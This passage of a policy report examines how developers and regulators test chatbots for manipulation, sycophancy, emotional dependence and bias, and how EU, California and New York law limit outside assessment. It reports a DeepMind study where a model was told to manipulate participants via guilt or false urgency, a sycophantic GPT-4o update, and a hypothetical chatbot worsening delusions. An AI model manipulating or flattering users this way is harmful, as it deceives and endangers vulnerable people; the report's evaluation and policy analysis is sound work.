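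A tester can also play the part of a deluded user, or have another model do it, and check whether the chatbot agrees with the delusion or encourages the user to get help. This takes hours instead of weeks and puts nobody at risk. But simulated users are imperfect substitutes. In a Google DeepMind study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones.

### What developers test in 2026

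*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The study is the most detailed test of manipulation that a developer has described. Google ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one choice. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Participants then faced decisions that seemed to involve real money, such as whether to invest a bonus.

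In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more effective on policy, but it did strengthen people's existing views on investments. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. A developer that only counted manipulative phrases would therefore get a poor estimate of how much its model influences people.

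The results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reassuring result from American volunteers may therefore be weak evidence of how the same product affects users elsewhere.

Google DeepMind designed the test and ran it on its own model. The company consulted outside experts on which tactics to count, and independent academics chair the board that supervised the ethics of the research. Akbulut and colleagues published their materials, so outsiders could repeat the experiments. But the study doesn't measure emotional dependence, and its measures of whether people changed their minds don't separate honest persuasion from manipulation.

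Other developers have published less about how they measure manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among those whose public documents mention manipulation or related ideas, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the companies test for it. Transluce's review of OpenAI's internal tests is useful, but it can't show what happens to users over several months.

### Testing in days and testing over months

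AISI's work is evidence against the simple claim that concern about catastrophe leads people to neglect manipulation. Although the institute has a security remit, its staff helped run the largest comparison of AI and expert persuaders and a careful trial of emotional attachment to AI. In June 2026, AISI also published a benchmark that tests, in five languages, whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

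A narrower criticism still holds, because these are research projects, mostly on models that were already public, and nobody outside the companies routinely checks each new chatbot for its effects on users before release. Persuasion research also has some of the secrecy of weapons research. AISI does not share most of the transcripts from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

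Time is a much bigger obstacle to testing for dependence than money. Invited testers may get only days with a new model, which is too short to observe attachment over four weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers about £12 an hour. At that rate, 2,000 people chatting for ten minutes on each of 20 days would cost about £80,000, well below the price of a basic frontier audit, though staff and surveys would add to it.

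But only some of the work takes that long.

| Problem | What testers could check in days | What takes weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion of the public | Whether the model will argue for falsehoods, and how far one conversation moves volunteers | Whether opinions stay changed, and whether the model can influence people who did not agree to a debate |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model's judgement changes to match the user's opinion | Whether flattered users make worse decisions |
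| Emotional dependence | How strongly the model seeks a relationship | Whether users become attached or withdraw from other people |
| Reinforcement of delusions | How the model answers a simulated user with delusions | How often real users get worse, which also requires usage records |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests a way to connect the two columns. They also had an AI model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking their answers to 100 prompts were. The average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the same scale, the typical 2025 model fell between the trial's unmodified Llama and its most relationship-seeking version, in a range where the trial had found growing attachment.

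Evaluators could run long trials on released models every year or two to measure how warmth affects users, then score the warmth of each new model or major update in an afternoon. Drug researchers similarly establish the effect of a dose in a long trial, then measure the dose in each new batch. A high score would justify a closer look before release. This approach would work only if warmth affects people in much the same way across models, which nobody has established. It would also need separate trials for teenagers, since Kirk and colleagues studied only adults.

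## How legal definitions of severe risk limit what outside assessors examine

Evaluators could score each new chatbot for warmth in an afternoon, but they may need the developer's permission to do so before release. Whether a law requires the developer to give them access depends on which risks the law counts as severe enough to need outside assessment.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example of this, because both sides of the dispute argued over its exact wording. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code sets out one way to comply. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, with advice from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose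 AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside testing.

### From a mandatory list to an optional one

The drafters published three drafts before the final code. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, lists the systemic risks in the first draft, from November 2024, as cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The draft also included possible additional risks, such as those to public health.

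The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, separated two groups of risks more clearly. It required companies to treat five risks as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination", such as through the widespread use of a model in important automated decisions. It also required them to consider a looser group of risks, including invasions of privacy and sexual images made without consent.

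In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the mandatory group of risks to a list headed "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, false content and threats to democratic processes.

| Subject | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
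| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Discrimination | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Privacy | Company must consider it | Optional | Company must consider it |
| Public mental health | Not named | Not named | Company must consider it |
| Conditions of data workers | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Critics called the assessment of additional risks "optional", which fits the drafters' commentary better than the rule itself. The commentary described additional risks that companies "may choose to assess". Under the rule, a company had to select for assessment any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if that risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". A company could rely on that condition to leave out discrimination.

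In December, the drafters chose the mandatory risks partly by asking whether a developer could meaningfully assess them and whether anyone had shown how. Discrimination was on the resulting list, so they had not judged it impossible to test. The March draft dropped these practical criteria because they might change or depend on the company.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters said in March that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets dealt with them better. Defenders of narrow testing recommend this division of labour, but the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disputed it law by law. The drafters also left room for companies to add risks,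 because they did not want to fix a list that might soon look too short.

A joint letter from civil-society groups and academics, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning*, answers two further arguments for the change. One was that companies would find it easier to comply if the code built on safety frameworks that many of them already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. This is a strong objection, because if companies leave bias out of their own policies and the law then copies those policies, the companies have in effect decided what the law requires of them.

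The other argument was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. The letter replies that they arise in both, and that the Act gives model developers duties regardless of other companies' duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the signatories, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses the same engine. The comparison works well for prejudice against a dialect, which a model can carry into every product built on it, but less well for a hospital's choice of cut-off, which concerns how the hospital uses a product.

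Some critics suspected political pressure. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, who thought there was pressure from the United States. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, recall a participant at a workshop on the code who wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. These accounts make pressure plausible but don't show that it changed the list of mandatory risks. In *EU AI Act*, the company Hugging Face also objected to that list and hoped that regular updates would let companies focus on more immediate concerns.

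### Capability or reach

The legal dispute is mostly about Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through the products and companies that use the models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

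The drafters read the definition's opening words as a condition that every systemic risk must meet. On this reading, a harm that older and weaker models cause just as easily is not systemic, however many people it affects.

The critics thought that a risk could also be systemic because many people use the model. Suppose an old model with 100,000 European users and a new one with 100 million both advise women to ask for 3% less in salary than men with the same experience. The bias isn't systemic on the drafters' reading, because it doesn't come from anything the new model does better, but it can be on the critics' reading, because the new model exposes a thousand times as many people to it.

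The critics drew on several other parts of the Act:

- Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, treats risks as growing with both capabilities and reach, and names harmful bias and discrimination among its examples.
- Article 51 lets the Commission place a model under the stricter rules if its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. Annex XIII lists criteria for this decision, including the number of users.
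- Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents, which under Article 3(49) include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act made a similar argument in a letter to the Commission, which Meyer published in full. They said that a model's capabilities and reach determine whether the strict rules cover it, and that the developer of any covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to rights and democracy. They wrote that making such assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement.

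The drafters read the sentence itself more accurately. Under Article 3(65), reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but the risk must still meet the requirement about capabilities. The lawmakers' account of their intentions is useful evidence, but they wrote it a year after the Act passed, and the definition they agreed to contains the words they now want to play down.

The critics' reading fits the rest of the Act better. A recital gives bias as an example of systemic risk, which would be odd if bias could almost never qualify. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also point out that the Commission could designate DeepSeek's R1 model because it has many users, even if its training used too little computing power to bring it under the strict rules automatically. On the drafters' reading, the harms caused by a model's popularity could be excluded from systemic risk even when the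 Commission designated the model because it was popular.

The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. It could take a middle position, in which a risk is specific to advanced capabilities if they make it substantially worse. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that discrimination would meet even the drafters' test, because Hofmann and colleagues found more dialect prejudice in larger models. That finding supports the argument under the middle position but not under the strict one, since even GPT-2, from 2019, showed the prejudice.

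After finishing the code, the drafters asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and hundreds of models may pass that mark within a few years. Limiting the obligations to frontier risks would protect small developers from expensive duties, but the Commission could also do that by raising the computing threshold, without narrowing what the largest companies must assess.

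### How an omitted risk leaves the assessor's remit

The March draft required companies, with some exceptions, to hire independent assessors before releasing a model. The assessors had to cover "all systemic risks identified" by the company, so they did not have to examine discrimination unless the company had identified it as a systemic risk.

CDT welcomed the rule but thought this limit unfortunate. Nothing required assessors to look for mistakes in the company's selection. An assessor hired to examine cyberattacks might notice that the model treated Polish and German job applicants differently, but would have no duty to investigate and no right to the time or information needed.

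The definition also affected testing after release. Companies had to give outside researchers free access to their models, including versions without some safeguards, and could not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. But the free access was for non-commercial research "related to systemic risks". A sociologist studying bias could still pay for an ordinary account, but might not qualify for the research programme or its legal protection.

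If discrimination had stayed on the mandatory list, companies would therefore have had to test for it internally and, for most new models, look for a qualified outsider to assess it. They would also have had to define levels of discrimination risk, including one they considered unacceptable. CDT noted that the March draft required companies to set these levels only for the mandatory risks.

### What the final code requires

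The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in final form on 10 July 2025, makes it mandatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

To find any others, a company must work through three steps:

1. List the risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, false content and public mental health. It must also take account of past incidents and what it has learned from models already in use.
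2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. The sources to consider include discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and the number of users.
3. Decide which of the risks are systemic.

The second step still follows the drafters' reading of the Act. The code gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. A company can therefore put discrimination on its initial list and then remove it after deciding that weaker models discriminate too.

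The company must describe this process in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An official who reads the report can ask why the company considered discrimination at the first step but had dropped it by the last. The March draft also required companies to document their selection, but a company is likely to find it harder to explain why it dropped a risk it had to consider than why it left out one it could ignore.

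#### When an outsider must test

For each systemic risk that a company identifies, it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Apart from negligible differences, it must score no higher than the earlier model on tests of general capabilities and of the risk in question. The company must also not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any change in the model's behaviour that is likely to increase the risk materially. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive weapons tests, but it is less reliable for harms to users. For example, before releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could sincerely have reported that it knew of no increase in risk.

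The second exception applies if a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting to look early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days. The company may then go ahead without an outside test, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for harms to users, since few evaluators specialise in them.

When the code requires an outside test, its terms are generous. It suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas some invited testers got only a few days in 2026. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, so a psychologist could qualify to test for harm to mental health. After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working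 days. But these rights, too, cover only the systemic risks that the company has identified.

#### What the critics won and lost

The critics won a duty for companies to consider discrimination, privacy and false content, and the final code explicitly added mental health. They also won a small change to the list of dangerous capabilities, which now includes any that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights. But they didn't get discrimination back among the mandatory risks, and outside evaluators still have no duty to check the company's selection of risks.

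The final wording on manipulation is in some ways narrower than the March draft's. The March draft included a model's own tendency to manipulate people in the risk, and the drafters' guidance applied regardless of the intentions of the company offering the product. The final text covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. That description fits an election campaign more easily than a chatbot that flatters its users.

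According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Axel Voss, another of the Act's negotiators, said his group still thought the code narrowed the law. The group also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes, while most companies had reportedly seen the full final draft. A technology industry association, by contrast, complained that the code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

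The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information or access to a model and order a recall. The public can't easily tell which additional risks companies have assessed since then, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's framework for models covered by the Act describes how the company will identify risks but doesn't include its decisions about particular models. Transluce's review of OpenAI's manipulation tests concerns one of the four mandatory subjects, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree to it.

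For each new model, the AI Office could publish which risks the company considered, which it judged systemic, and whether an outsider tested for them. It could do this without revealing any secrets, and critics could then see whether the duty to consider discrimination had led to any tests.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American state laws define severe risk more narrowly and put numbers on it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

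- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed a different definition in its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but these did not have to come from a single incident. It also covered a wider range of crimes that a model might commit without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

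Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the extent to which outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could truthfully report that no outsider was involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore limits what developers must tell the public about outside testing, whereas Europe's definition limits the testing they must arrange.

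A numerical threshold prevents a developer from removing a pandemic from its list by arguing about the meaning of "systemic", and it makes clear to a small company that the law doesn't require it to study every possible social harm. But because the deaths must occur in a single incident, the threshold excludes harms that build up one person at a time. A faulty model that contributed to 5,000 separate deaths would not meet it, even though one that contributed to 51 deaths in one explosion could.

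### A chatbot that worsens delusions

Suppose a new frontier model powers a chatbot with 200 million users in Europe and the United States. In long conversations it agrees with whatever users believe, and it seriously worsens the delusions of 10,000 users (one in 20,000). Over a year, 60 of those 10,000 die or suffer serious injuries in separate events. Nobody at the company intended any of this.

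**California.** The 60 deaths and injuries exceed the threshold of 50, but they don't come from a single incident. Even if the release of the faulty model counted as one incident, as a lawyer might argue, the chatbot has not helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and agreeing with a delusion would not normally be murder or assault if a person did it. The harm falls outside the definition, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess it or say whether an outsider did. The law's incident-reporting rules probably don't cover these deaths either, because those rules deal with matters such as stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm.

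New York's amended act would give the same result. Critics might have had a better argument under the version the legislature first passed, since it did not require a single incident and covered crimes of recklessness. But it required 100 deaths or serious injuries, so 60 would still have been too few.

The European Union code's definition of manipulation probably doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages one user to believe that the neighbours are spies and another that he has discovered a new law of physics. Such a chatbot has no strategy and doesn't target a population. Coverage would have been easier to argue under the March draft of the code, which included a model's tendency to manipulate people over several exchanges.

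The developer must still consider public mental health, and would then have to decide whether the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. It could argue that it wasn't, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached to a version of Llama 3.1, a much weaker model. A critic could reply that better memory and more convincing conversation make delusions worse, so the danger grows with capability. The evidence doesn't settle this, because no trial can safely compare how badly different models harm people with delusions.

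If the developer accepts that the risk is systemic, it must look for an outside evaluator. The suggested minimum of 20 working days is as long as the conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a trial of that length would leave no time to recruit volunteers or analyse the results. An evaluator could still test how the chatbot answers simulated users. If the developer decides that the risk isn't systemic, the code requires no outside test.

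Incident reporting doesn't depend on the same decision. The code gives a company 10 days to report a death after learning of its model's involvement, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health. The company must then consider those incidents when it next lists possible risks. Europe's rules could therefore eventually lead to an outside test, but perhaps only after people had been harmed.

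| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold for harm | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Must the developer consider this harm? | Yes, but it may decide that the risk isn't systemic | No | No |
| Must an outsider test for it? | Only if the developer calls it systemic, and with exceptions | No | No |
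| Must the developer report serious cases? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The EU could close much of this gap by requiring an outside evaluator to review the developer's list of possible risks and its reasons for removing any of them. It would not have to decide whether capability or reach makes a risk systemic. A reviewer who knew about mental health might notice that the developer had dismissed a mental health risk without reading users' complaints. Such a review would cost far less than testing for every harm on the list. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the code's first review in the summer of 2027.

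## Whether other laws lead anyone to test these harms

The EU code's drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list partly because they expected other European laws to deal with it. American defenders of narrow frontier testing hope employment and consumer protection laws will do the same. But a law can forbid a harm without leading anyone to look for it. Whether these laws can replace wider frontier audits depends on what each one covers (the model itself or only products built on it), whether it requires testing, whether an outsider must do the testing, and whether anyone has done it yet.

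In March 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) examined the four sets of rules the drafters had named: the rest of the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It concluded that none would fill the gap. The EU has since postponed part of the AI Act and applied the DSA's strictest rules to ChatGPT, so some of CDT's answers need revising.

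### Hiring software under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for "AI systems", which are finished products such as the software that scores applications for the hospital's nursing job. Annex III lists uses that make a system "high-risk", including hiring, credit and education. The provider of a high-risk system, here the software vendor, must look for and correct biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination. Defenders of the division of labour have this kind of test in mind.

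No vendor has to run these tests yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Commission proposed the change after companies and governments complained that the technical standards for showing compliance did not exist. Some countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission has a fair point, since a vendor can't easily prove that it meets standards that don't exist, but the delay means job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the tests.

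A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and Cooley explains that the exemption covers every copy of the same version. A vendor that sold its first copy in November 2027 could therefore sell the same software to new hospitals in 2028 without testing it for bias. Replacing the underlying frontier model might count as a significant change, and most vendors will eventually want to do that. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

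Once the rules apply, providers will mostly check their own work. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring, credit and education systems use "internal control", in which they compare their own system and paperwork with the Act's requirements and no outside body takes part. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

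CDT also objected that this part of the Act may miss biases that come from the model. A vendor must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or by giving customers better information. If GPT is biased toward one dialect, redesigning the scoring screen won't change that. Karvonen and Marks' experiments partly support this objection, because the fix that worked required access to the model's internals. Still, a vendor could compare several models and buy the least biased one, which is surely a design decision. It would need test results to choose well, and CDT noted that the draft code did not require developers to tell vendors what they had done to detect bias.

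Public authorities and some private companies that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. According to CDT, this leaves out the vast majority of organisations.

### A recruiter with a chatbot

Many employers will never buy hiring software, because they can paste résumés into an ordinary chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would cover some of this use by classifying a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Terms of service that forbid use in hiring would not be enough if the provider's advertisements showed recruiters using the product.

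This reading would resolve one of the strongest points CDT raised. CDT argued that the Act's duty to look for bias applies to a model's developer only if the developer also provides the high-risk system. Under the draft guidelines, a company that markets its own chatbot for every purpose would be providing a high-risk system, so it would have to examine the chatbot for bias in hiring.

But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. A developer can also avoid the duty by clearly ruling out hiring uses in all its materials. If a clinic still used the chatbot to rank nurses, the clinic might become responsible, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A clinic with one part-time recruiter is unlikely to know this, and even less likely to test the chatbot for bias.

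The EU has moved faster on sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling systems meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers a general-purpose product if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the EU's explanation of the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. A developer could hardly demonstrate that without testing. The explanation also allows for legitimate red-teaming with illegal material where national law permits it. The ban doesn't require outside testing, but it gives developers a strong practical reason to test their own products for a present-day harm.

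### Data-protection law

The GDPR covers harms that involve information about identifiable people. For example, if a chatbot falsely tells users that a named teacher has a criminal record, the teacher can complain that the company is processing inaccurate personal data. The GDPR does not cover the error when a chatbot gives a million people the wrong date for an election, because the date is not information about anyone.

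Companies must assess the risks before they process personal data in ways that could seriously affect people's rights, but they do these assessments themselves. It is uncertain how much of this requirement applies to a trained model. CDT points to a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities. The board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law. It listed measures that could make a model anonymous but did not require any of them.

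Data-protection law has been as much an obstacle to bias testing as a help. To find out whether a real hiring system treats religious minorities or disabled people fairly, a tester needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and the GDPR gives such information special protection. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use it to look for bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to companies that use those systems and to developers of other systems and models, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The new article states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

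The permission also requires that the company not pass the protected data to any other party or let one see it, which could hinder outside audits. An outside auditor would have to work from totals or write tests for the company to run. Matched-prompt tests avoid this problem because they use imaginary applicants, but they can't show what happened to real applicants.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

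CDT's answer on the Digital Services Act (DSA) is now its most outdated. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In March 2025, CDT wrote that these rules would cover few developers, because a company would have to both build a general-purpose model and run a platform or search engine of that size.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Search Engine Journal reports that about 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit,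 Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the extra rules by January 2027. It will then have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being.

This list covers bias, false information and manipulation, three of the four harms that critics want outsiders to examine. The argument over Article 3(65) of the AI Act doesn't arise here, because the DSA applies its strictest rules to services based on how many people use them. OpenAI therefore can't leave out a harm by arguing that older and weaker models cause it too.

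But the designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and people also use ChatGPT for many other things. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Commission regards it as a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it counts as one.

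Whether the DSA assessment covers ordinary chat matters most for emotional dependence. A voter who asks ChatGPT where to register will probably trigger a web search, so the rules clearly apply. A user who tells it that nobody else understands them will probably get a reply written without a search. If the assessment excludes ordinary chat, the DSA will cover harms to voters much better than emotional dependence.

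A Commission official told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had said earlier that a model could come under the DSA as part of an already designated service. A companion app with 10 million European users and no search function would not be subject to the DSA's strictest rules, even if its users became very attached to it.

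#### What the auditors and researchers could see

OpenAI must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. This comes closer to what critics of frontier testing want than any other European rule on present-day harms. The duties start in January 2027, so the first audit may not be finished until early 2028.

The audit may also involve less testing than its name suggests. The auditor judges whether OpenAI met its duties, including the duty to assess risks. It might read OpenAI's assessment of emotional dependence and find the method reasonable without testing the chatbot itself. CDT cites an early analysis of the first risk assessments by social networks and other large platforms, which found that the assessments focused on what users posted and included too little about the design of the services. OpenAI would find it harder to neglect design in this way, because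 the chatbot itself generates most of what its users read.

The DSA's data-access provisions may be more useful than the audit. Academics and other researchers who pass an official vetting can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them. For example, a researcher could ask how often Europeans question ChatGPT about voting rules, a figure that studies of false information have so far lacked. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

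Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Such data is useful on a social network but probably of little use on ChatGPT, where nearly all conversations are private.

The 2026 regulation also connects the DSA to the AI Act. If a chatbot counts as a very large search engine, checks of its compliance with the AI Act start from its DSA risk assessments and audits. The AI Office, which already supervises OpenAI's models, now also supervises products that OpenAI builds on them. A single regulator can therefore trace a bias from the model into ChatGPT, which partly answers CDT's complaint that the law separates models from products. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could presumably refuse to let the AI Office use an unpublished part of a DSA audit to enforce the AI Act.

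CDT's answer on the Digital Markets Act still holds, because that law restrains powerful "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require anyone to assess risks to rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could now plausibly name OpenAI a gatekeeper for its search service, but this would not lead to more testing for bias or manipulation.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City already requires outside testing for bias, which the European rules mostly lack. Cunningham and Witt (2026) date its hiring law, Local Law 144, to July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

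The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and reports an "impact ratio". If the hospital interviews 12% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for women is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so the hospital could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though this would give rejected women useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the city's rules instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. In the hospital example, 588 of the 1,000 applicants scored above 60, so the median is slightly above that. Women did almost as well as men at a cut-off of 60, with a ratio of 0.97, and would probably do nearly as well at the median. The published audit could therefore look reassuring even if the hospital interviewed only people who scored above 80, where the ratio is 0.6. An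 auditor who follows this formula doesn't have to look at the employer's cut-off, even though defenders of the division of labour say that bias depends on it.

Many employers fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. A recruiter who gives equal weight to a score, a reference and a covering letter needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues looked for published audits at 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18. Outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

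The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

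Enforcement that relies on complaints works poorly here, because applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither the tool nor an audit. An employer that ignores the law entirely is therefore harder to catch than one that publishes a flawed audit.

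The fines, at up to $1,500 per violation per day, look large enough, since a single violation that lasted a year could cost about $547,500. But if the city caught only one such employer in a hundred, the expected cost of ignoring the law would be about $5,500, which might well be less than the price of an audit. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. If it follows through, the law could work much better than it did in its first two years.

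### Other American laws on discrimination

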